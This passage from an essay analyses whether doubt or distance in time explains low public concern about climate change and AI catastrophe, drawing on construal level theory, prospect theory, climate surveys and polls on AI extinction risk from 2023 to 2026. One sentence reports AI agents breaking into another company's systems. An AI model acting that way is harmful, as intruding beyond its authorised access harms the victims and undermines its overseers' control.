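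People picked an average of 4.53 abstract descriptions when the move was likely and 4.62 when it was unlikely. The difference is 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.11. An experimenter would need about 32,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and half of the earlier experiments on distance had 70 or fewer. Of the other three kinds of distance, time had an effect of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment, and space had an effect of 0.04. Social distance had a negative effect, which disappeared when the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding more flattering.

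In a published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory argue that the project fell short of good practice. They say many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language they were reading, some translations lost the intended meaning, and the descriptions of distance were confusing or weak. They also say the laboratories did not check the actual manipulations.

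This last point has some merit. The laboratories asked people who had taken part in a different experiment to rate how distant a 5% or 95% chance felt, after explaining what that kind of distance meant. The ratings for the two chances differed greatly, but the explanation may have told people what answer to give. The other complaints are weaker for probability. About one participant in six failed a question about the instructions, but excluding them made little difference to the result. The result also didn't vary noticeably between countries or languages. The positive results in the reply, from a reanalysis and a new experiment, are for distance in time.

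*Construing hypotheticals* suggests a better defence of the theory. If people describe an unlikely action more abstractly only when they compare it with a likely one, the laboratories should have found no difference, because each participant read about only a 5% chance or a 95% chance. However, everyone in the Swedish picture experiment had both a likely and an unlikely task, and they performed equally well on both. This doesn't rule the defence out, because the experiment measured how people perceive pictures, not how they describe actions.

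On present evidence, telling people that an ordinary event is unlikely has little or no effect on how abstractly they picture it. The claim about AI could still be true, because it requires only that doubt makes a catastrophe feel remote and that people worry less about dangers that feel remote. But the experiments on construal level don't give it much support.

### When people know the odds

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, points in nearly the opposite direction. On this theory, people multiply how bad an outcome would be by a decision weight, which depends on its probability but usually isn't equal to it. Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for the weight in 1992. For losses it is

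w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

With an exponent of 0.69, a 5% chance of loss gets a weight of about 11%. In the calculation, 0.05^0.69 is about 0.127 and 0.95^0.69 is about 0.965. Their sum is 1.092, which becomes 1.136 when raised to the power of 1/0.69, and 0.127 divided by 1.136 is about 0.11. If the exponent were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

| Probability of loss | Decision weight |
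|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

People give unlikely losses more weight than their probability warrants, and likely losses less, with the switch at a probability of a little under 40%. This helps to explain why people buy insurance. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a typical person would pay about £8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing £100, although the average loss is only £5.

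The curve is steepest at the two ends. Eliminating a 5% risk removes 11 points of weight, while reducing a 10% risk to 5% removes only 6, even though the probability falls by the same amount. People should therefore find a promise to eliminate the smaller risk much more attractive than a promise to halve the larger one.

A decision weight is different from a belief, so someone who pays £8 may know that the chance is 5%. The weight applies to the probability a person accepts, which may differ from the one she hears. If an expert tells her that the chance of AI catastrophe is 5% but she thinks it is 0.1%, the formula gives a weight of under 1%.

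Another part of the theory works against concern about very large disasters. In the 1992 version, the size of a loss is raised to the power of 0.88, so a loss a thousand times as large feels only about 440 times as bad. For extinction, this could cancel out much or all of the extra weight that people give to a small probability.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from the choices of 25 graduate students, who considered hypothetical gambles of a few hundred dollars with probabilities of 1% or more. The 0.1% row in the table is outside that range, and human extinction is much further from anything they tested. The students also knew the exact odds, which nobody knows for AI catastrophe.

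### When people learn from experience

People can learn about a risk by reading the odds or from experience, like a driver who has made the same trip to work a thousand times without an accident. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared these two ways of learning by giving 100 students a series of choices between gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could press two buttons on a screen to sample outcomes from each gamble as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

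In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, which suggests that the 10% chance worried them. Only 28% of those who had sampled the gambles accepted it. Likewise, students who read about a small chance of a good prize often chose the gamble, while those who learned by sampling mostly didn't.

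Much of the difference comes from the samples people see. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that happens one time in ten. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this explains most of the difference. They replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, and found that prospect theory then predicted most of the choices well. On their account, people who learn from experience have no special disregard for rare events, and many of them have just never seen one.

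Someone who has never seen a rare disaster will probably act as though it can't happen, whatever the reason, but the reason affects what might change their mind. More information should help if they have drawn sensible conclusions from a small sample, though it may not if they disregard rare events even after seeing them as often as they really occur.

In 2006, Weber applied these findings to global warming to explain why it didn't yet scare people. Few people had personally experienced serious consequences that they could attribute to climate change, so most relied on statistics and other people's descriptions. She argued that worry moves people to take precautions, and that remote, abstract statistics produce little worry. Low-probability events therefore usually cause too little concern, but too much just after one has happened.

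Weber's argument conflicts with a simple reading of prospect theory, which implies that people overweight small risks they know about only from a description. The conflict arises partly because prospect theory describes choices between gambles, in which an experimenter tells people about the danger and asks them to decide. Someone choosing between gambles has to consider a 10% chance of losing 32 points, but can go for months without thinking about the climate or having to make a decision about it.

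### Rounding down, and fear

People sometimes ignore small probabilities entirely. When Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979, they warned that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities, and so either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them. The 1992 formula, a smooth curve for a typical person, leaves out the tendency to ignore them.

Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey found both responses in the same experiment in 1993. They sold participants insurance against losing money, and the bids for the least likely losses fell into two groups. Some people bid nothing, and others bid much more than the average loss. An average can hide such a split. If half the public ignores a 5% risk and the other half gives it a weight of 22%, the average weight is 11%, as prospect theory predicts, although nobody gives it that weight.

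People also have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 2001 that people judged a chemical plant about equally dangerous whether it had a one in 100,000 or a one in 10 million chance of causing a death. People distinguished between the two risks only when given detailed comparisons with more familiar ones.

Strong feelings can have the opposite effect, making people give small chances too much weight. In 2001 Rottenstreich and Hsee asked some people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20, and others how much they would pay to avoid a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The typical price for avoiding the loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, it was $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%.

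In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on this experiment to describe what he called probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, he argued, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He was concerned about the consequences for law, because a frightened public may demand expensive protection against a very unlikely danger, and governments may provide it. By his argument, someone who can clearly imagine the worst may worry as much about a 1% chance of it as a 20% chance, so doubt may not keep people calm about a vivid danger.

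### What the theories predict for AI catastrophe

Suppose a nurse hears on the radio that experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, and a year later hears that they have raised it to 5%. She has never seen an AI disaster and knows AI mainly from a chatbot that helps her write emails.

Construal level theory predicts that she will at first picture the danger broadly, as the end of humanity rather than a series of events in particular places, and that the new figure will make her picture slightly more concrete. Judging by the experiments that researchers have repeated, any such change will be too small for her to notice. The theory also leaves open whether she will worry more, because distance could make her think more about how terrible extinction would be and less about the difficulties of preventing it.

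Prospect theory predicts that if she believes the experts, she will give the danger more weight than its probability. When they raise their estimate fivefold, that weight should rise a little less than threefold, from 4% to 11%. Her attitude should change most per percentage point earlier, when she first accepts that extinction is possible.

If she goes by experience, the radio reports will affect her less than the chatbot. She has used it hundreds of times without harm, and each use adds to her sense that AI is safe. That conclusion is sound for chatbots, but her experience with them is weak evidence about more powerful systems. A serious accident could make her see AI as dangerous instead, just as Weber expected experience to change people's views of climate change. But she can never learn from experience how often extinction occurs.

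If someone rounds small chances down to zero, a new estimate won't matter to her until it crosses the level she takes seriously. That level might be 2% for her and 20% for her neighbour, so the same news could transform one person's attitude without changing the other's. If the danger frightens her, she may be as worried at 1% as at 5%, and an expert who lowered the estimate would do little to reassure her.

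Most of these theories allow doubt to reduce concern in some people, but only the accounts based on experience and on rounding predict that it usually will when a small risk is described to people. Neither account depends on psychological distance, because a person who has never seen a rare event, or who treats 1% as zero, can be unconcerned without picturing the event as far away.

Researchers could test which account fits best by giving different groups different probabilities, such as 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and asking each group how worried they are and how far away the danger feels. They would need to look at the spread of answers as well as the average, because a public that is half indifferent and half alarmed needs a different explanation from one that is mildly concerned throughout. They would also have to ask what probability each person believes, since many will not accept the figure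 they are given.

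## Whether time was the main kind of distance for climate change

The contrast with AI holds only if climate change failed to worry people mainly because it seemed too far in the future. Researchers have surveyed the public about all four kinds of distance from climate change, so we can check whether it did.

Time could have been the main kind of distance because more people felt it than felt the others, or because it was associated with the largest drop in concern. These can differ, since a kind of distance that few people feel may still explain why those few are less concerned.

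### The British survey of 2010

Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people aged 15 and over across Britain for Spence and colleagues between January and March 2010. People may have been more doubtful about climate science than usual, because the press had covered controversies that winter over emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and over forecasts of melting glaciers.

| Kind of distance | Question or statement | Answers |
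|---|---|---|
| Time | When, if at all, will Britain start feeling the effects? | 41% said it already was |
| Space | My local area is likely to be affected | 53% agreed, 30% disagreed |
| Space | It will mostly affect areas far away | 32% agreed, 49% disagreed |
| Social | It is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 45% agreed, 32% disagreed |
| Social | It will mostly affect developing countries | 46% agreed, 36% disagreed |
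| Doubt | I am uncertain that it is really happening | About 25% agreed |
| Doubt | Its seriousness is exaggerated | 40% agreed |
| Doubt | Most scientists agree that humans are causing it | About 25% disagreed |
| Doubt | What causes it? | 18% said mostly or entirely natural processes |

Spence and colleagues wrongly describe the 41% as a majority. But very few people thought the effects were more than 50 years away or would never come, so most of the British public did not see climate change as a problem for the distant future. Among the questions about spatial and social distance, only the one about developing countries had more people giving the distant answer than the near one. The people who gave the distant answer may simply have been right, because poorer countries are likely to suffer more.

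### Which kind went with low concern

Spence and colleagues measured concern with three questions, about climate change in general, its effects on the respondent, and its effects on society. They then used a regression to estimate how concern varies with each answer when the others stay the same. The coefficients are standardized, and the coefficient for doubt is −0.350. If one person is a standard deviation more doubtful than another but gives the same answers about time, place and people, we should expect the first to be 0.35 standard deviations less concerned.

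| Measure (higher means more distant) | Coefficient in the regression | Correlation with concern on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt (four questions combined) | −0.350 | −0.61 |
| Impact on people like me | −0.300 | −0.60 |
| Impact on my local area | −0.176 | −0.54 |
| When Britain will feel the effects | −0.119 | −0.47 |
| Mostly affects developing countries | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Mostly affects areas far away | 0.014 | −0.11 |

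Doubt was the strongest predictor of low concern, and time was the weakest of the four predictors that made a clear difference. Spence and colleagues found the same pattern for people's willingness to cut their energy use, except that impact on "people like me" was a slightly stronger predictor than doubt.

Spence and colleagues did not print the right-hand column, but it follows from their coefficients and from the correlations between the questions. For time, the calculation starts with its own coefficient of −0.119. It then adds each of the other coefficients multiplied by how closely that measure went with time:

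−0.119 + (0.452 × −0.350) + (0.391 × −0.300) + (0.455 × −0.176) ≈ −0.47

The two remaining measures add almost nothing. People who expected the effects later were clearly less concerned, but three quarters of that link comes from their also being more doubtful or more likely to think climate change would spare their area and people like them.

A survey that interviews people once can't show whether distance in time or doubt came first, so it can't show which one accounts for that shared part. A man who thinks climate change is a hoax will answer "never" to the question about time because he doubts it will happen. But a woman who hears only about the year 2100 may start to doubt the forecasts because the date is so remote. If most people are like her, the regression misses much of the effect of time, because it holds doubt constant.

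The comparison was also uneven, because Spence and colleagues used four questions to measure doubt and only one to measure time. People misread questions and answer carelessly, and combining several answers cancels out some of these errors, so a scale usually predicts better than a single question. We can make a rough allowance for this. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the questions in a scale agree with each other, was 0.71 for the doubt scale. If the four questions were equally good, the average correlation between them would be

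0.71 / (4 − 3 × 0.71) ≈ 0.38

and a single question would correlate with concern only √(1 + 3 × 0.38) / 2, or about 0.73, times as strongly as the whole scale. This reduces the correlation for doubt from −0.61 to about −0.45, which is no stronger than the −0.47 for time. Doubt may therefore have come out ahead of time largely because Spence and colleagues measured it better.

The wording of the doubt question also strengthened its link with concern. Someone who thinks the seriousness of climate change is exaggerated will almost certainly say she is less concerned about it, so the question partly measures concern itself. The question about "people like me" has a similar problem, because one of the three concern questions asked about effects on the person answering. Spence and colleagues also suggest that people who expect larger effects will be more likely to think the effects will reach them.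 If so, the answers may reflect how bad people think climate change will be as well as how near it feels.

The doubt scale also covers more than hypothetical distance. It includes doubt about the causes of climate change, though not the widespread uncertainty about its effects. The survey is therefore good evidence that time was not the strongest predictor of low concern, but much weaker evidence that the strongest was doubt about whether climate change was happening.

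### One kind of distance or four

Ranking the four kinds of distance makes sense only if people distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues surveyed 217 Australians in 2014 and 216 in 2016, and found that people often didn't. In the first survey, participants rated their agreement with 18 statements covering all four kinds. Their answers were similar for each kind. In a principal components analysis, which summarises many answers with a few underlying scores, a single score accounted for 58% of the variation. The correlation between distance in time and doubt was 0.87, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters.

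The questions themselves probably explain some of this. Four of the 18 statements combined two kinds of distance, such as one that said climate change would not change "my life, or my family's lives anytime soon". People also tend to answer a long list of similar statements in a similar way. In the same survey, Wang and colleagues also asked people to move sliders between near and far, and on this second scale the correlation between time and doubt was lower, at 0.62. Time was one of the kinds of distance that people felt least on this scale. Most people placed climate change very near in time and thought it very likely, but many put it about halfway along the scale for place and for the kind of people affected.

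Scores on the 18 statements also correlated strongly with a separate measure of scepticism about climate change (0.79 in 2014 and 0.74 in 2016). Wang and colleagues did not think the statements about doubt explained this, because the answers about all four kinds of distance were so similar. Feeling far from climate change and being sceptical about it may have much the same effect on what people do.

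In *The Future is Now*, Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) randomly gave 333 Australians messages that made climate change seem either near or far. They found that people's sense of distance had four separate components: place, time, social distance and uncertainty. The messages affected concern entirely through uncertainty and social distance, and time played no significant part.

This may be weaker evidence against time than it looks, because the messages barely changed how near in time climate change felt. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, compared how much the messages changed each kind of distance. The messages accounted for 5% of the variation in social distance, 3% for place, 2% for uncertainty and 1% for time, and the change for time was not statistically significant. If a message doesn't make climate change feel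 nearer in time, we can't use it to learn whether feeling nearer in time would change concern. The result is more informative about place, because the messages did change how near climate change felt in space, but this did not explain the change in concern.

Keller and colleagues reviewed 84 studies and found that people generally had little doubt that climate change was happening, and often felt further from it in space than in time. In one of these studies, 587 Swiss pupils saw climate change as near in time and fairly certain, but far away in space and socially distant. Doubt and social distance predicted their concern, while distance in space did not.

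In interviews, farmers, water managers and others were sure that climate change was real but less sure how, when and where they would feel its effects. Keller and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be part of the other kinds of distance. For example, a farmer may be certain that the climate is changing but not know whether drought will reach his valley in five years or fifty. His distance from the problem is hard to classify as only time or only doubt.

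Researchers have also studied doubt less often than time. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, of which 12 looked at time, 12 at space, 10 at social distance and 7 at hypothetical distance. These counts don't show which kind matters most, but they mean researchers had fewer chances to find an effect of doubt.

### The case for time

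Spence and colleagues give reasons to think that time matters, as do Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, but neither group ranks it above the other kinds of distance. Their reasons make a better case for time than the regression does.

One reason is that climate change may have begun while its worst effects are still far away. Brügger and colleagues point out that the climate system responds slowly, so many consequences of today's emissions will not appear for several decades. Maiella and colleagues cite work by Anthony Leiserowitz, who found that people generally think the effects are happening now but will be more severe in the future. Respondents to the British survey said only when they thought the effects would start. A gardener who had noticed her roses flowering early could truthfully say that Britain was already feeling the effects, and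 still expect flooded cities only in her grandchildren's lifetime. Her answer would count as near in time, although the effects that might frighten her were distant.

People also discount the future unevenly. Spence and colleagues explain that people greatly prefer a benefit now to one later, but care much less about which of two future dates it comes on. For example, a man might choose £100 today over £150 next year, but prefer £150 in eleven years to £100 in ten. Cutting emissions is like the first choice, because people pay now and the benefits come later.

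If nearly everyone discounts the future in this way, surveys like the British one won't detect it. A regression can show why some people are more concerned than others, but not why everyone is less concerned than they would be if the same harm were due next year, because nobody in the sample faces the harm that soon. Time could therefore have a small coefficient and still be the main reason concern was low across the country. The same is true of doubt, but doubt varied a good deal between people in 2010, so a survey had a better chance of detecting its effect.

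Some evidence suggests that people's general attitude to the future matters. In a study of 361 Israelis that Keller and colleagues describe, only people who tended to consider the future consequences of their actions treated global warming as a priority alongside other risks. Wang and colleagues found that the same tendency was one of the best predictors of willingness to make sacrifices for the environment, with coefficients of 0.37 in 2014 and 0.25 in 2016, compared with −0.19 and −0.09 for distance from climate change. However, this tendency is part of a person's character and doesn't measure how far away climate change feels. People who have it may also be more careful or less sceptical about science.

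Other findings don't fit well with the idea that distance in time reduces concern. Stewart, Chapman and Davis (2023), in *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts*, found that American students more often worried about climate change's effects on future generations than about its effects on their own ability to earn a living. If distance in time mattered most, the students should have worried more about their own careers, which were only a year or two away. But they may have thought climate change was unlikely to affect their careers at all, in which case the finding is partly another example of doubt.

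Singh, Zwickle and colleagues (2017), in *The perceived psychological distance of climate change impacts*, found that people's support for measures to adapt to climate change did not depend on when they expected the effects. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which students watched a video of declining rainfall in Western Australia. Everyone saw the same map, but the dates varied so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Greater distance in time was associated with more environmental action, the opposite of what we would expect if distance in time discouraged people from acting. Neither study measured concern as its main outcome, and the experiment included only students, but if time were the main barrier, its effect should have appeared in at least one of them.

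Time may have mattered more before 2010. Spence and colleagues describe a traditional view of climate change as a danger to future generations, and that view rests partly on research from 1998. If most people held it in the 1990s, and the public has since come to see the effects as already happening, then time may have been the main kind of distance in that earlier period.

### How many people still doubt it

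Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion polls in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that most people think climate change is happening now and close by. Reynolds (2024) summarises their figures in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*. In 12 of 27 international polls, a consistent majority thought climate change was already occurring, or would within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. In one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives.

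Fewer people agreed with stronger claims. In a British poll, only 21% said climate change had already affected them significantly. This fits the gardener's view, since a person can notice some effects without thinking that the serious ones have arrived.

For doubt itself, Wang and colleagues asked Australians to choose between four views.

| View of climate change | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| It is not happening | 6% | 3% |
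| I have no idea whether it is happening | 4% | 6% |
| It is happening, but is a natural fluctuation | 32% | 35% |
| It is happening, and humans are largely causing it | 58% | 56% |

In the Australian survey, about one person in ten denied that climate change was happening or didn't know. In Britain in 2010, about a quarter said they were uncertain, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Someone who is 80% sure that climate change is happening could agree that she is "uncertain" and still choose one of the last two views in the Australian survey. The difference may therefore have more to do with the questions than with the country or the year.

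Doubt about the cause was much more common, shared by about a third of Australians. These people don't find climate change hypothetical in the ordinary sense, because they think it is happening. They may still doubt the forecasts, because the forecasts assume that emissions drive the warming. A survey that groups them with people who deny climate change altogether will greatly overstate how common hypothetical distance is.

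### How far the contrast with AI survives

The evidence does not support the premise that time was the main kind of distance for climate change. By 2010, more people in Britain saw climate change as mainly a problem for poorer countries than saw it as a problem for the distant future. Doubt and social distance predicted low concern at least as well as distance in time did. The best remaining argument that time was the main kind is that everyone gives less weight to harms far in the future, which the surveys were not designed to test.

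Without that premise, it is hard to argue that time distanced people from climate change as doubt distances them from AI risk. Doubt seems to have accompanied low concern in both cases, or at least the climate surveys give some reason to expect that it will for AI. This weakens the argument that the two need different remedies. Campaigners have tried to reduce doubt about climate change, for instance with messages about scientific consensus, and their experience may be more useful for AI than the contrast between time and doubt suggested.

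Climate change and AI could still differ in how many people doubt the threat. Suppose doubt lowers a person's concern by one point on a four-point scale. If one person in ten doubts climate change, as in Australia, average concern falls by 0.1 points. If seven in ten doubted that AI catastrophe would ever happen, it would fall by 0.7 points. Doubt could then be a minor reason for low concern about climate change and a major one for low concern about AI. Whether this is so depends on how many people doubt that AI catastrophe will happen, which the climate surveys didn't measure.

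Doubt about climate change and doubt about AI catastrophe also concern different things. The British statement was about whether climate change "is really happening", which people can settle by looking at temperature records. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so doubting it is more like doubting that the worst climate forecasts will come true. Those who expect AI doubt to fade as climate doubt did would need to show that equally good evidence can reduce it before a catastrophe occurs.

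## What the public thinks about AI catastrophe, and why some people are unconcerned

If an AI catastrophe feels remote because people doubt it will happen, then doubt should be common, and the people who aren't worried should be the ones who have it. There are enough polls about extinction from AI, mostly from the United States, to check this roughly. But the results depend so much on the question asked that the same public can look alarmed or indifferent.

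### How many people say they are concerned

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that in the first poll, in April 2023, 19% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned, and 40% were not very or not at all concerned. Concern was slightly lower when YouGov repeated the question that November.

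| When | US adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, and the last one from YouGov (2025), which also gives 37% for March 2025. Concern fell by ten points while AI was improving quickly, then rose by six between March and June 2025. The June poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the rise is only a little more than chance could produce.

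Liberals and conservatives have moved apart since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023.

Other pollsters asked about extinction that September, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report on the same poll, adds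 that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though they would rather slow AI development than stop it.

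The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted for ABC News and *The Washington Post* between 9 and 13 October. In the poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%).

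There is less evidence from other countries. Politico's September poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. According to 72news.ru, the share who see such risks ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, but its US figure of 47.7% matches the 48% of Americans who wanted to pause AI development, so the other figures probably measure support for a pause too. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls, including their own in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

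### How the question changes the answer

| What people did | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Said how concerned they were about AI threatening human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rated the risk of AI destroying humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| Rated the risk of human extinction from AI | US, October 2026 | 33% high |
| Said whether extinction from AI was likely | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
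| Picked up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% picked AI |
| Wrote down three likely causes of extinction | Britain, 2024 | 9% wrote AI |
| Named their two most important issues | US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |

Some of these differences mostly disappear on a closer look. Politico's 63% includes people who saw only a moderate risk. Only 37% called the risk significant or destruction almost certain, which is close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high.

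Concern is harder to interpret, because people can worry a lot about something they think is unlikely. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, objects that questions about worry don't separate how people feel from what they believe will happen. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The difference probably doesn't mean that people think extinction is more likely than losing a few hours' work.

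The wording of the questions matters too. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of humanity, and Quinnipiac about AI that "could potentially threaten" it. Someone can be concerned about a potential threat and still be fairly confident that humanity will survive. Some of the concern may also be about people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

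In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI before 2100. The median answer was 15%, though the most common was about 1%. Around 30% of people gave a figure between 0 and 4%, including 13% who said zero. So about 70% gave at least the 5% that Carlsmith had called disturbing. Some of these answers must be guesses by people who had never thought about the question, and guesses can easily skew high because there is much more room above 5% than below it.

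People mention AI much less when they have to think of dangers themselves than when they choose from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear and similar weapons in 42%, pandemics in 37%, asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%, and AI in 9%. The year before, when YouGov gave the British public a list of possible causes, 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

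If people feel silly mentioning AI, they are probably embarrassed by its association with films, which would fit the idea that the danger seems imaginary. If they just don't think of it, they may have no view about how likely a catastrophe is, and any doubt or belief a pollster records will be one they formed when asked.

### How many people doubt that it will happen

Doubt can explain more of the low concern about AI than about climate change only if more people doubt the AI threat. About one Australian in ten denied that climate change was happening or had no idea whether it was. In 2023, 13% of Americans put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, and in a 2026 Politico poll, 22% saw no risk or a very small one. By these figures, firm doubt is more common about AI than about climate change, but it is still a minority view.

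A looser definition of doubt, which counts everyone who did not say extinction from AI was likely, covers 73% of voters in the 2026 survey, though some of them probably had no opinion. If doubt again lowers a person's concern by one point, average concern would fall by 0.2 points on the strict definition and 0.7 on the loose one.

The strict definition is probably the better guide to concern. Someone who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity doubts it in the loose sense of thinking it probably won't happen, but a moderate risk of everyone dying is a good reason to worry. The 22% who see little or no risk are about as numerous as the 25% who told Quinnipiac that they weren't concerned. If they are mostly the same people, strict doubt separates the unconcerned from everyone else, but we can't tell whether they are from two separate polls.

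### Why people who expect catastrophe still rank AI low

Nearly three quarters of Americans are concerned about AI's effect on human survival, but the public still gives AI low priority, and that may be what needs explaining. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

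The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It asked the same people whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct and what their top two issues were, which almost no other pollster has done. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters said extinction was likely and 6% named AI as a top issue. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

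Voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely to name it as a top issue than voters who didn't. If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without naming AI, about 2% did both, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, between 5% and 6% named AI, or about 4% of the whole sample.

Because of rounding, the 7% could be anything from about 6% to 9%. Doubt still can't be what keeps AI off most voters' lists, because if every voter came to think extinction likely and then behaved like those who already do, the share naming AI would rise from 6% to at most 9%.

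Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think voters see worrying possibilities in the abstract, but the danger "stays theoretical" until it affects their own lives. This resembles hypothetical distance in the sense that the danger feels imaginary. If they are right, a danger can feel unreal even to people who call it likely, like the software engineer who gives it a 20% chance and compares it to science fiction. But this is an interpretation of the result, because the poll did not ask voters how real the danger felt.

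Distance in time would explain the result equally well. A voter who thinks AI will probably end humanity, but not for 200 years, has little reason to make it her top issue in a midterm election. She ranks it low because of the timing, not because she doubts it will happen, but the question she answered doesn't measure when she expects it.

Other explanations don't involve distance. People who have only two choices may put issues that affect their ability to pay their bills first. Voters may also choose issues on which they expect one party to do better than the other. In the October poll by Ipsos, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, even though two thirds thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate it. Someone who fears AI but expects neither party to do anything about it could reasonably vote on healthcare instead.

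AI ranks much higher when people rate each fear separately instead of choosing between them. Researchers at Chapman University ask Americans every year how much they fear each item on a long list. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above climate change. These fears are about politics and the economy, though, so the results are weak evidence of how much people fear extinction.

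### What people who disagreed said in 2023

The best evidence on why people dismiss the risk is a few years old. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then recruited 1,101 more Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and why. Two researchers sorted the explanations given by the 342 people (about 31%) who disagreed.

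| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

On a simple reading, the table shows that doubt about whether AI catastrophe will happen and doubt about when it will happen are almost equally common, with about 80 people giving one and 74 the other. Both are much less common than competing worries. That would weaken the premise that doubt about whether catastrophe will happen is the main kind of distance.

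But several of the less common reasons also express doubt about whether a catastrophe will happen. A person who says that AI "will always rely on humans", or that a computer can't want anything, is explaining why it won't. One answer could contain several reasons, so the percentages can't be added together, but the share of people who gave at least one reason of this kind must be between 23% and 39%. At 39%, doubt about whether a catastrophe will happen would be much more common than doubt about when, and about as common as competing worries.

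The researchers also sorted answers only by what people explicitly wrote. Someone who wrote "AI is nothing to worry about" would not have been counted as denying that AI will cause extinction, though she probably thinks it won't. This makes doubt look rarer than it was.

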